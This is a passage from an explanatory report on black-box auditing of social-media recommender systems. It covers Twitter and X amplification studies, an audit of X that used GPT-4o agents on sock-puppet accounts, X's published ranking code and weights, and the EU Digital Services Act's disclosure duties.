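*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* calls platform-run experiments the strongest way to identify cause and effect, but notes that they are rare and depend on the company's discretion. Even the Twitter experiment had some contamination, because people with chronological feeds saw posts that people with ranked feeds had retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured effect too small.

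The result also depends on whether the auditor measures parties or individuals. When Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians, party membership made no significant difference. This can happen because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose ranking doubles the reach of each of a party's two politicians from 100 users to 200. If their audiences never overlap, the party's reach doubles too, from 200 to 400. If the politicians have separate audiences in the chronological feed but the ranked feed shows both to the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero.

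Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured impressions in their simulation and also found that, across all users, right-wing members of the French parliament gained more from ranking than left-wing ones. Posts by far-right members appeared 69.6% more often in ranked feeds than in chronological ones.

The researchers then separated users by political leaning, which they inferred from the politicians each user followed. In general, the closer a politician was to the user's own position, the more ranking increased that politician's impressions. Far-left users saw 42.2% more posts from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist LREM. The one exception was that far-left users also saw up to 102.4% more of some far-right politicians. These politicians were close to the users in their strong hostility to elites, though not on the left–right scale.

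Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that engagement-based ranking "merely favors content aligned with users' ideological preferences". Such a ranking could still produce an overall tilt. In an invented example, 60 users lean right and 40 lean left. In the chronological feed, each sees ten posts from their own side and two from the other. Ranking increases posts from each user's own side by 50% and reduces posts from the other side by 20%.

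| Posts | Chronological impressions | Ranked impressions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 60 × 10 + 40 × 2 = 680 | 60 × 15 + 40 × 1.6 = 964 | 42% |
| Left-wing | 40 × 10 + 60 × 2 = 520 | 40 × 15 + 60 × 1.6 = 696 | 34% |

The ranking treats both sides identically, but right-wing posts gain more because a larger share of their audience already agrees with them.

The simulation offers a possible explanation for the tilt that Huszár and colleagues found, whose mechanism they left open. It doesn't refute their finding, and if a party gains more exposure than its rivals, that may matter in an election whatever the cause. Nor does the simulation show that the mix of users accounts for the entire tilt, even on the simulated platform. The researchers could have tested that by recalculating the averages with equal numbers of users on each side.

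The models had no input for political views, so their political effects must have come through other variables, probably data on who follows whom. This is the proxy problem from the redlining example. An auditor could not have learned from even a complete list of inputs that the ranking favoured politicians close to the user's own views.

### How far the results apply to Twitter

The simulation differs from Twitter's recommender in several ways, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't intend to replicate it. The simulation gives likes and retweets equal weight, whereas Twitter predicted many more kinds of engagement and weighted them differently. The posts came from only about two thirds of the accounts that an average simulated user followed. The users were unusually political, and a ranking might work differently for people who mainly follow football.

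The type of model matters too. *Impacts of personalization on social network exposure* (Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman, 2024) applied several ranking methods to the same archived Twitter posts and found that simpler algorithmic feeds distorted users' view of their network significantly more than a deep-learning recommender did. Twitter used deep learning, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a simpler method based on decision trees, so their figures of 30% and 40% may be wrong for Twitter. The argument about how many posts the ranking can choose from should still hold for any ranked feed.

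The simulation also treats sessions as independent, so a like on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's feed. It therefore can't show how long an audit needs to run or whether a feed becomes more partisan over time. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) includes this feedback between engagement and ranking in a theoretical model, where giving more weight to likes and shares amplifies misinformation.

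Some evidence from the real platform supports the result on political leaning. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 sock puppets on X and found that left- and right-leaning accounts both saw more of their own side, although new accounts that followed nobody got a right-leaning feed.

Researchers can also show real people feeds from a known algorithm. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment on a miniature platform. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short political and social posts, and about 1,000 others then read feeds that different algorithms had compiled from those posts. With this design, researchers don't have to simulate how people respond, but the participants don't have years of past activity on the platform.

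## X: using AI agents to separate user attributes from user behaviour

Many audits compare accounts that differ both in who they appear to be and in what they do. Suppose one sock puppet poses as a 70-year-old woman and likes posts about gardening, and another poses as a 25-year-old man and likes posts about football. If X shows them different posts, the auditor can't tell whether the difference is due to age and gender or to the likes. Studies of real users have the same problem, and it is worse when they sort users by politics, because auditors often infer politics from likes and follows, which X's recommendations have already influenced.

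Audits can avoid confusing user attributes with user behaviour by using sock-puppet accounts that don't react to posts. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye and colleagues used 120 accounts, of which 90 followed chosen politicians and news outlets and 30 followed nobody. None of the accounts reacted to posts, partly because left- and right-leaning accounts might have reacted differently. The results therefore describe what X recommends to users who scroll without reacting.

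The AI-agent audit of X mentioned in earlier sections had its sock puppets react to posts, but gave many of them the same behavioural policy. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read each post and decided how to react, under instructions to act as a particular person. The researchers then changed one attribute visible to X, such as the birth date, on some of the accounts. *AuditAgent* (2026) proposes similar agents because scripted puppets behave unlike real users and break when a site's layout changes.

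The quantity the researchers wanted to measure is the policy-conditional signal response:

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here π is the behavioural policy, s₀ and s₁ are two values of a signal, such as declared ages of 25 and 70, and Y is the outcome, such as the share of political posts in the feed. E is the average over many accounts, since even identical accounts get different feeds. If political posts make up 18% of the feed for accounts with policy π and a declared age of 70, and 15% for those with a declared age of 25, the signal response is 3 percentage points.

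Agents with the same policy can still act differently. Once their feeds differ, the policy produces different likes, which change the feeds further. The signal response includes these later effects, as it should if the aim is to learn how the signal affects someone with that policy over several weeks.

### Fourteen personas

The researchers drew 14 personas from US census data and Pew Research Center's nine political types of American voters. Eight leaned left and six leaned right. One was a Black woman under 30 from Tennessee with a bachelor's degree, whom Pew would class as "Outsider Left".

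Each persona had four groups of accounts. For the woman from Tennessee, the baseline group had women's names, birth dates that made them under 30, and IP addresses in Tennessee. A second group had birth dates that made them over 65, a third had men's names, and a fourth had IP addresses in Arizona. In all four groups, GPT-4o was instructed to act as the young woman from Tennessee.

The researchers planned 20 accounts per group, or 80 per persona and 1,120 in total. They give 1,120 as the size of the audit, but 294 accounts failed X's verification and only 826 ran, about 15 per group. These accounts ran between 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, and 28 November, and half were active for 12 days or fewer.

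Before the experiment, GPT-4o chose from X's suggestions whom each account would follow. Each account then had eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on the algorithmic feed ("For You") and four on the chronological one ("Following"). GPT-4o could like each post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

### More toxic and right-leaning posts

The researchers calculated amplification as in the simulated Twitter, but compared the share of each type of post in the two feeds instead of its reach or impressions. They used one automated classifier to find toxic (abusive) posts and another to find polarising posts, which set social groups against each other in moral terms.

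| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

The −4.0% for toxic posts and the −6.1% and −1.4% for left-leaning posts are not significantly different from zero. The largest percentages are for the rarest posts. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, while political posts rose from 38% to about 43%.

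Right-leaning posts gained about equally among both kinds of persona. The researchers infer that X gave everyone more right-leaning posts instead of giving people more of what they agreed with. But in the simulated Twitter, ranking mostly favoured the user's own side. The simulation left out posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which X's algorithmic feed includes. X may also have had unusually many right-leaning posts to recommend just after a Republican victory.

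The tilt was stronger on an account's first day, when amplification was 29.8% for right-leaning posts and −21.7% for left-leaning ones. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that new accounts that followed nobody had a right-leaning feed. An audit of accounts several years old might find a smaller tilt.

The early decline may also reflect a weakness in the design. Each account used both feeds, so liking a post in one could affect the other and make the two more alike. The researchers argue that this effect was small, because amplification barely changed after the first week. But amplification would also have levelled off if the feeds had stopped becoming more alike after a few days, in which case the true amplification is larger than the table shows.

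### Small average effects of age, gender and location

To estimate signal responses, the researchers used a different outcome, what they called the algorithmic lift, which is the share of a type of post in the algorithmic feed minus its share in the chronological feed. They tested three signals on six outcomes: the five in the table and the share of posts by authors with many followers.

Averaged over all personas, only two of the 18 effects were significant at the 5% level. An older declared age increased the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban state reduced the lift for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

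Some of these averages are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. For gender and political posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.45 to +3.25 points. The two feeds differed by about 5.4 points, so presenting as male could have added more than half that amount without the audit detecting it.

The researchers then estimated each effect separately for each persona. For all six outcomes, they rejected the hypothesis that every persona-level effect was zero. Because the average effects were close to zero, this suggests that a signal moved some personas' feeds in one direction and others' in the opposite one. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 12.6 expected by chance.

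That is reasonable evidence that the results weren't due to chance alone, but weak evidence about any particular persona. Each comparison has about 15 accounts on each side. Judging by the spread in the pooled results, the margin of error for one persona is around 11 percentage points for political posts, twice the average difference between the feeds. Only very large estimated effects can be significant in such a small comparison, so the significant ones are probably exaggerated. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

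The 26 effects are also not independent, because each persona's three treatment groups share one baseline group. If those 15 baseline accounts happened to be unusual, age, gender and location could all appear to matter. The standard error formula also tends to understate uncertainty somewhat with groups this small, which would raise the expected number of false positives above 12.6.

One persona happens to provide a check for false positives. Its location changed from one part of California to another, but the researchers could choose proxy servers only by state. X would have seen a Californian address either way, so any significant effect of location for this persona would probably be a false positive. The researchers could create similar checks for all 14 personas by randomly splitting each baseline group in half and comparing the halves.

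### Did X register the signals?

Each account's registration included a birth date, so X certainly received the age signal. X had to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. The researchers write that nobody outside X can verify such inferences.

This seems too pessimistic, at least for gender. X says account holders can see the gender and age range it has inferred for them, and the approximate location of their IP address. The researchers could have checked these settings for all 826 accounts. If X had guessed the intended gender for only half of them, the measured average effect would have been much too small, as with the likes that TikTok never recorded. Users can also correct most of this information, so an auditor could set the gender directly instead of relying on a name.

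There is good reason to think these signals matter to X, which states that it uses inferred interests, age and gender for account suggestions, recommendations and timeline ranking. An earlier version, X's *Additional information about data processing*, contained this statement before the experiment. The statement doesn't include the weight of each inference, and a later section examines what X's published code adds.

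The mention of account suggestions creates a problem for the audit, because the agents chose whom to follow from those suggestions. If X suggests different accounts to people with different declared ages, declared age also affects the chronological feed. Suppose an older birth date raises the share of right-leaning posts from 15% to 18% in the chronological feed and from 19% to 22% in the algorithmic one. The difference between the feeds is 4 points at both ages, so an auditor who compares only that difference reports no effect of age, although the older user sees more right-leaning posts in both feeds. Reporting the effect on each feed separately would reveal the increase.

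### What all the accounts had in common

The agents also shared many inputs that the researchers didn't vary. Every account was new, ran in an automated desktop browser, used an email address from the same disposable-inbox service and connected through the same proxy company. All the profile pictures were computer-generated images without people. Random assignment stops these shared inputs from favouring one group, but the results may not carry over to established accounts used on phones.

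X might also have recognised that the accounts were related. According to X's *About personalization based on your inferred identity*, the company may link an account to email addresses that partly match the user's own, and can use information from one browser or device to personalise X on another. If it linked some of the agents' accounts, the history of a "male" account could have influenced the feed of a "female" one, which would make the groups look more alike.

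X locked some accounts until they verified their email addresses, evidently because it found them suspicious. The researchers found no sign that accounts in one condition dropped out sooner than those in another. They set aside the 294 accounts that never started, arguing that accounts with identical instructions are interchangeable, so losing some only makes the sample smaller.

Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 started in the baseline group (78%) and 191 in the group with a changed location (68%). Differences this large among the four conditions would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the losses may not have been random. X may have rejected the accounts with the most suspicious addresses or names, and the remaining accounts could then differ between groups in ways that the instructions don't capture.

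### Does the language model's bias cancel out?

GPT-4o doesn't behave like a typical user of X. It opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and ignored 37%. In 243,259 decisions, it followed only 13 new accounts. It was instructed to engage with at least one post in every five, which may partly explain its behaviour. It judged each post separately, with no memory of the previous ones, so it couldn't track how many it had ignored or lose interest in a subject after seeing it repeatedly.

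The agents were also slow, handling about 25 posts per account per day, or only three per session if all eight sessions went ahead. The daily figures are therefore noisy, since a dozen posts in each feed would include a toxic one only about every other day. The delay may itself have been a signal to the recommender. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm predicted, among other things, whether a user would linger on a post for at least two minutes.

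The researchers reply that the agents need only follow the same policy in every group and act realistically enough to trigger personalisation; they don't need to imitate people faithfully. Any bias that adds the same amount to every group's results cancels out when one group's results are subtracted from another's.

That is correct for additive bias, but an agent's actions depend on what X shows it, so its bias is more likely to multiply an effect than to add equally to both sides. In an invented example, X initially shows younger accounts 10% right-leaning posts and older accounts 12%. A typical person's reactions raise each share by a tenth, to 11% and 13.2%. An agent that opens replies far more often raises each share by half, to 15% and 18%. The effect of age is then 2.2 percentage points for the person and 3 for the agent.

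The agents can therefore show that X responds to a signal for at least some behaviour, but they can't reliably show how strongly X responds to it for real users. Repeating the audit with a second language model, or with instructions that lead the agents to open fewer replies, would show how much the estimates depend on how the agents behave.

The fixed policy also limits the audit to the direct effect of each signal. The audit does not measure differences in treatment that arise because older and younger people behave differently.

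### Comparison with experiments on real users

The field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the best check on the comparison between the two feeds. Of their 4,965 participants, several hundred installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds in summer 2023. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed, close to the 23.3% measured with agents. Liberal posts were 3.1% more common, whereas the agent study found no significant change. This is fairly good agreement, given that the studies took place more than a year apart and used different classifiers.

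The feeds were less alike. Liberal posts made up 32% of the real users' chronological feeds, compared with only 6.5% for left-leaning posts in the agents' feeds, even though most of the personas leaned left. The classifier in the agent study counted a post as left-leaning only if it clearly endorsed a left-wing position, which may explain part of the gap. But conservative posts made up about 15% in both studies, so the stricter definition probably doesn't explain all of it. GPT-4o may have chosen accounts that a real left-leaning user would not have followed.

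Data from real users also suggest that X may not promote right-leaning posts equally to everyone. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, a relative increase of about 72%. For Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, a relative increase of about 3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the agent audit's, which measured shares of all posts, not only political ones.

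Some effects appear only when people can change their minds and habits. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on political attitudes.

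A likely reason is that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept the accounts they already followed. (The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in other ways.) The agents followed almost no one, so their audit could not have detected this process. The process also means that the algorithm influences even a chronological feed, because it helped determine whom the user follows. Comparing the two feeds can therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

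Milli and colleagues compared the first ten posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 real users in February 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. The increase in hostility was significant for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. This fits the agents' results for polarising posts better than their results for toxic posts, which increased only for left-leaning personas. Milli's participants also rated the political posts in the algorithmic feed as less worth seeing than those in the chronological one, and a language model's ratings would be poor evidence of what people want.

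*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used the same data to examine why right-leaning accounts gained visibility. Their advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for how agitating their posts were, whether the accounts were verified and whether Elon Musk, X's owner, had replied to or reposted them. The algorithm may therefore have rewarded a style of posting instead of a political position. However, if Musk gives accounts attention because of their politics, controlling for that attention removes part of the effect of politics on visibility. The agent audit did not separate style from politics, so posting style could also explain its result for right-leaning posts.

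None of these studies of real users changed a person's apparent age, gender or location, so they can't confirm the agent audit's most original finding, that such signals affect different personas in different ways. Researchers could test this for gender with volunteers, because X lets people correct the gender it has inferred. They could ask a random half of the volunteers to change that setting and then compare the two groups' feeds. The volunteers would have their own histories and phones. They might also change how they use X once they knew what the experiment was about, a problem the agents avoid.

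## X's published code: what disclosure reveals and what it leaves out

Publishing a recommender's code is one possible remedy for undisclosed inputs, and X is the only major social network to have tried it. The company, then called Twitter, released a large part of its recommender's code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk promised that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company updated the code in July 2023 and September 2025.

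Researchers found the first release less useful than Musk had promised. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Twitter's ranking came from models trained on users' past behaviour, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the release did not include those models. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the code as highly redacted and incomplete, though nothing suggested that the published parts were fake.

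In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) published a detailed audit of the September 2025 version of X's published code. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code, and that one did not examine a recommender system.

### Tracing decisions back from the feed

The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code. Reading all of it would take too long and would still miss settings that X stores elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead started with the code that assembles the "For You" feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They used X's public statements to choose which components to examine, and language models to help trace references between files. They then checked every claim against the code themselves.

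A trail that left the repository was a dead end. They also sorted the components into four grades:

- **Class I, fully inspectable.** The code contains both the rule and its values. An example is the formula that turns an account's raw reputation score, r, into a number from 0 to 100. It is 130 + 5.21 ln(r), rounded and kept within that range, so doubling r adds about 3.6 points.
- **Class II, parameter-dependent.** The rule is visible, but X can set its values elsewhere. The code multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author, but 0.75 is only a default.
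- **Class III, interface only.** The code calls an outside service and uses the answer. This is how posts get labels from Grok, X's language model.
- **Class IV, opaque.** The code contains only a name. An internal table lists "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into feeds, but nothing in the release explains how a post gets onto the list.

Outsiders may not be able to predict an outcome even when they can inspect the whole rule. X published its reputation formula but not the data it uses to calculate r, so outsiders can't work out an account's score.

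### Following one reply

To show how the grades combine, Bekavac and Mayer trace one reply from the set of about 1,700 candidate posts that X starts with for a viewer's feed. The reply's author has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of its Premium subscription, and the viewer does not follow the author.

| Step | What the code shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | About 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow | Which sources are on, and how many posts each supplies |
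| First filters | Removal of duplicates, posts already seen and posts over 48 hours old | Nothing |
| Fetching information | The author's checkmark, a similarity score for viewer and post, and Grok's labels | How outside services produce the score and the labels |
| Ranking | 15 predicted probabilities and a formula that combines them | The model that makes the predictions, and the weights |
| Adjustments | A factor of 0.75 for an author the viewer doesn't follow, and another 0.75 for a reply | Whether X uses these values |
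| Later filters | Removal of posts that Grok labels as gore, adult content, spam or violent | Whether the filters are on, and what counts as spam |
| Final mix | The positions of ads and about 20 other modules | The product that supplies a row of videos |

In the ranking step, a model called Navi predicts how likely the viewer is to like the reply, repost it, answer it and so on. The code multiplies each probability p by a weight w, adds the results and applies the adjustments:

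score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅) × adjustments

With the default values, the adjustments for this reply come to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

All 30 weights in the release default to zero. If X used those values, every post would score zero and the formula couldn't rank them, so the real weights must be somewhere else. The code allows 22 of the weights to take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor can't tell from the code whether the corresponding kinds of engagement raise or lower a post's score.

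The code also has an option, off by default, to randomize the weights for each user each day. If X switched it on, two identically configured accounts would have different weights on the same day, which is one more reason for auditors to run duplicates.

### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that the feed can reach depends on something X didn't release.

| Part of the system | What is missing |
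|---|---|
| Ranking | Navi; Phoenix, an alternative model that is off by default; the real values of the 30 weights |
| Scores about users | The service that supplies similarity scores; the data and settings behind reputation scores |
| Grok's labels | The prompts and model; the definitions of the labels; the identities of the topic categories |
| Lists that X maintains | The source of the evergreen table; the source of an index of evergreen videos; the rules for assigning checkmarks other than the blue one |
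| Other | The product behind the row of videos; the switches that turn Grok's labels, Phoenix and other components on or off |

The missing switches make an audit especially difficult because they determine which other components matter. Grok's labels and the extra routes for evergreen posts are off by default, but X may have turned them on for everyone, for some experiment groups or for nobody.

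### A language model as a source of hidden inputs

When its labels are on, Grok supplies 13 pieces of information about each post, including whether it is spam, whether it is low quality, how much it resembles "slop", and its political inclination. Some of the labels feed into the ranking model as well as the filters. The release defines none of these terms, so an auditor knows that a "low quality" label exists but can't tell which posts will receive it.

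X could publish a missing weight as a single number, but Grok's judgement of a post depends on a prompt and a very large model, and it may change if the model runs again. X stores one set of labels per post, so the feed uses consistent labels, but an outsider with the same prompt and model could still get different ones. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors would need the stored labels as well as the prompt and model.

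A reader could also easily mistake the political label in the code for an influence on the feed. A developer commented that it is used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, adjustment or model input that uses it. But if X turns on a logging option, the system records how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts it served to each viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. The release doesn't show what X does with those records.

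### Code that no longer runs

The repository also contains three pipelines from 2023, which X left in place when it rebuilt the feed in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references in them to parameters that the release no longer defines. The current feed never runs this code, so the missing definitions do not affect it.

Some of the leftover code in X's repository would be newsworthy if the feed still used it. One piece filters out posts from "competitor" accounts, and another lets posts by verified authors skip a requirement that someone in the viewer's network has liked the post or follows the author. An auditor who searched the repository for suspicious names could easily report, wrongly, that X does these things today. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made this kind of mistake themselves if they had not checked which code the feed can reach.

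### The 2026 releases

On 20 January 2026, X released a rewritten recommender in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this code because they had already begun their study when it appeared, and X's help pages still pointed to the older repository. Musk had pledged to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026), but the repository page for X's 15 May update lists only three sets of changes in total (X, 2026).

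Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X left the ranking weights out of the January version "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, complained that X had released the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann judged the release less transparent than it first appeared, because a Grok-based model now controlled the selection.

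On 13 August X published much more, including the weights, the filters and the code for training Phoenix, which now ranks the feed. The codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It is hard to see what security risk justified withholding the weights in January but not in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists many of them:

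| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Some readers took the weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note saying that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of likes and reports. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a predicted 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the first probability adds 0.025 to the post's score and the second subtracts about 0.012.

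Weights from the wrong year can put posts in the wrong order. In 2023, Messing found a document in a related repository that gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. In August 2026 the ratio was 10. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 5% chance of liking post B and a 2% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, post B ranks first when the ratio is 27, but post A ranks first when it is 10.

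| Weights | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: like 1, reply 27 | 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 | 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59 | B |
| 2026: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.125 | A |

The August release fills several of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code, but the probabilities still come from a trained model. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for outside experiments. It does not appear to have published the trained model that ranks real users' feeds, or the prompts used to produce its language-model labels. An outsider can therefore calculate a score from invented probabilities, as above, but not what a particular user would see.

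### Inputs worth testing

Published code is still a much better source of ideas than guesswork. Many users already suspected that a paid checkmark gives an author more reach. The March 2023 code confirmed it, multiplying the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Doubling a post's score lifts it only above competitors that scored less than twice its original score, so it doesn't double the post's reach. The 2025 code no longer has those multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown effect.

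The 2025 code passes the viewer's Premium status to the system that sets the ranking parameters, so X could use different weights for subscribers. Few people would have guessed that the viewer's own subscription might matter. An auditor could test whether it does by buying subscriptions for a randomly chosen half of the sock puppets. The AI-agent audit of X varied age, gender and location but not subscription status. If the feeds differed, the auditor still wouldn't know why, since paying may also make an account look less like a bot.

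Testing the effect of the author's checkmark is harder, because the auditor needs accounts that post as well as accounts that read. Half of the posting accounts would subscribe, and the auditor would count how often each half appeared in the readers' feeds. In the 2025 version of the code, one of the similarity scores exists only for posts with at least nine likes, which most test posts would never get. The August version boosts posts that have few views and come from authors with up to 1,000 followers. Results from small new accounts might therefore not apply to established authors.

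According to Antipov, a negative reaction affects the ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. A sock puppet that opened posts from direct links and reported them would send the recommender no signal, much like the TikTok accounts whose likes went missing. An auditor who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that reporting posts has no effect on the ranking.

The code is less helpful for understanding the inputs that the AI-agent audit did test. X says it uses inferred age and gender in ranking, but the 2025 release doesn't show how much they affect ranking, because it omits both the model and the full list of Navi's inputs.

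Any list of inputs also goes out of date. X said its January rewrite had eliminated hand-engineered features, according to PPC Land, so a variable that Navi used in 2025 may not be an input to Phoenix. An auditor should check the newer code before paying for a hundred subscriptions.

X's new "Under the Hood" tool lets users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts over the past month. Auditors can't use it to find out whether X suspects a typical sock puppet, which is new and never posts, because the tool requires at least ten posts in the past month and Antipov reports that the pilot covers only a random selection of accounts at least a year old. The tool also covers only the reach of an account's posts, not how X chooses what the account sees.

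### Is this the code that runs?

Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to release the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but reading the code doesn't show what is running on X's servers.

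Even authentic code may describe only some users' feeds. Antipov notes that some of the August parameters depend on the user's experiment group. The live system also changes faster than the repository. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would be updated every 24 to 48 hours, yet the older repository received only two substantive updates over the next two and a half years.

Bekavac and Mayer therefore recommend combining code audits with sock puppets, which can show whether a mechanism is active and how much it changes the feed. Sock puppets could also test the published code. The August version removes posts more than 48 hours old before ranking them. If older ordinary posts kept appearing in the puppets' feeds, the code could not fully describe the live system. Finding none would be weaker evidence in X's favour, since many other systems would also leave out old posts.

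## The EU Digital Services Act: legal duties to disclose inputs and data

The DSA makes some disclosure compulsory, whereas X chose which code to publish and when. Much of the detail, though, goes only to regulators, audit firms and approved researchers. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission decides which services qualify and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

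The Digital Services Act, as the Council of the EU adopted it, contains six duties relevant to undisclosed inputs. They apply only to the largest services, except for Article 27, which also covers smaller platforms.

| Article | What the company must do | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language | Everyone |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Users, who can compare the versions |
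| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The audit firm, and the public through an edited report |
| 40(3) | Explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms on request | Regulators |
| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers data for studying risks to society | Those researchers |
| 40(12) | Give access to data that is already public on the service | Eligible researchers, including those at non-profits |

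Under Article 72, the Commission can also order a company to give it access to its databases and algorithms, as the law firm Freshfields notes. With these powers, a regulator could settle questions that sock-puppet audits can't. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, November 2026) reported on EU action over an effect that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021 and Aarne failed to reproduce. But outside auditors may never see the data regulators obtain, because regulators can use it only to check compliance and must protect trade secrets.

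### What a parameter statement leaves out

Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must state at least the criteria that are "most significant" in choosing what to recommend, and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". The platform can give these reasons without giving numbers, and can leave out lesser criteria. According to the recital reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 70*, the aim is to inform users about how recommender systems affect what they see, but an auditor designing an experiment needs much more information.

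The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* quotes the definitions TikTok gave its auditor. They describe the main parameters as "broad categories of signals" and list three: user information, content information and interaction information.

| What an auditor needs | What TikTok's list provides |
|---|---|
| A complete list of inputs | Three categories, each of which could cover many variables |
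| The values TikTok holds for a given account | Nothing |
| The weight of each input | No numbers |
| Notice of changes | Nothing, if the change is within a category |

If TikTok started counting a video as watched after ten seconds instead of five, the list would still be accurate, because viewing time is interaction information either way. But a sock puppet that watched every video for seven seconds would no longer count as having watched any of them. The list would also be accurate whether or not "user information" included a score for how likely an account is to be a bot.

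A complete list would not help most users much, because recommenders can combine hundreds of components and models with billions of learned weights. Platforms could still publish a short explanation for users and a technical list for auditors.

Article 38 may be more useful for black-box audits than Article 27, because it gives auditors a second feed, without profiling, for the same account. They could train two groups of sock puppets on different interests, with identical training within each group, then switch them all to the version without profiling. If the feeds still differed more between the groups than within them, the platform would probably still be using the accounts' histories. TikTok's auditor found that TikTok's version without profiling uses location, so an auditor would have to keep location the same in both groups.

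### The first compliance audits

Under Article 37, a professional firm audits the company every year to check whether it obeys the law. Unlike in a black-box audit, the company must give the firm "all relevant data", let it onto its premises and answer its questions. The firm's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

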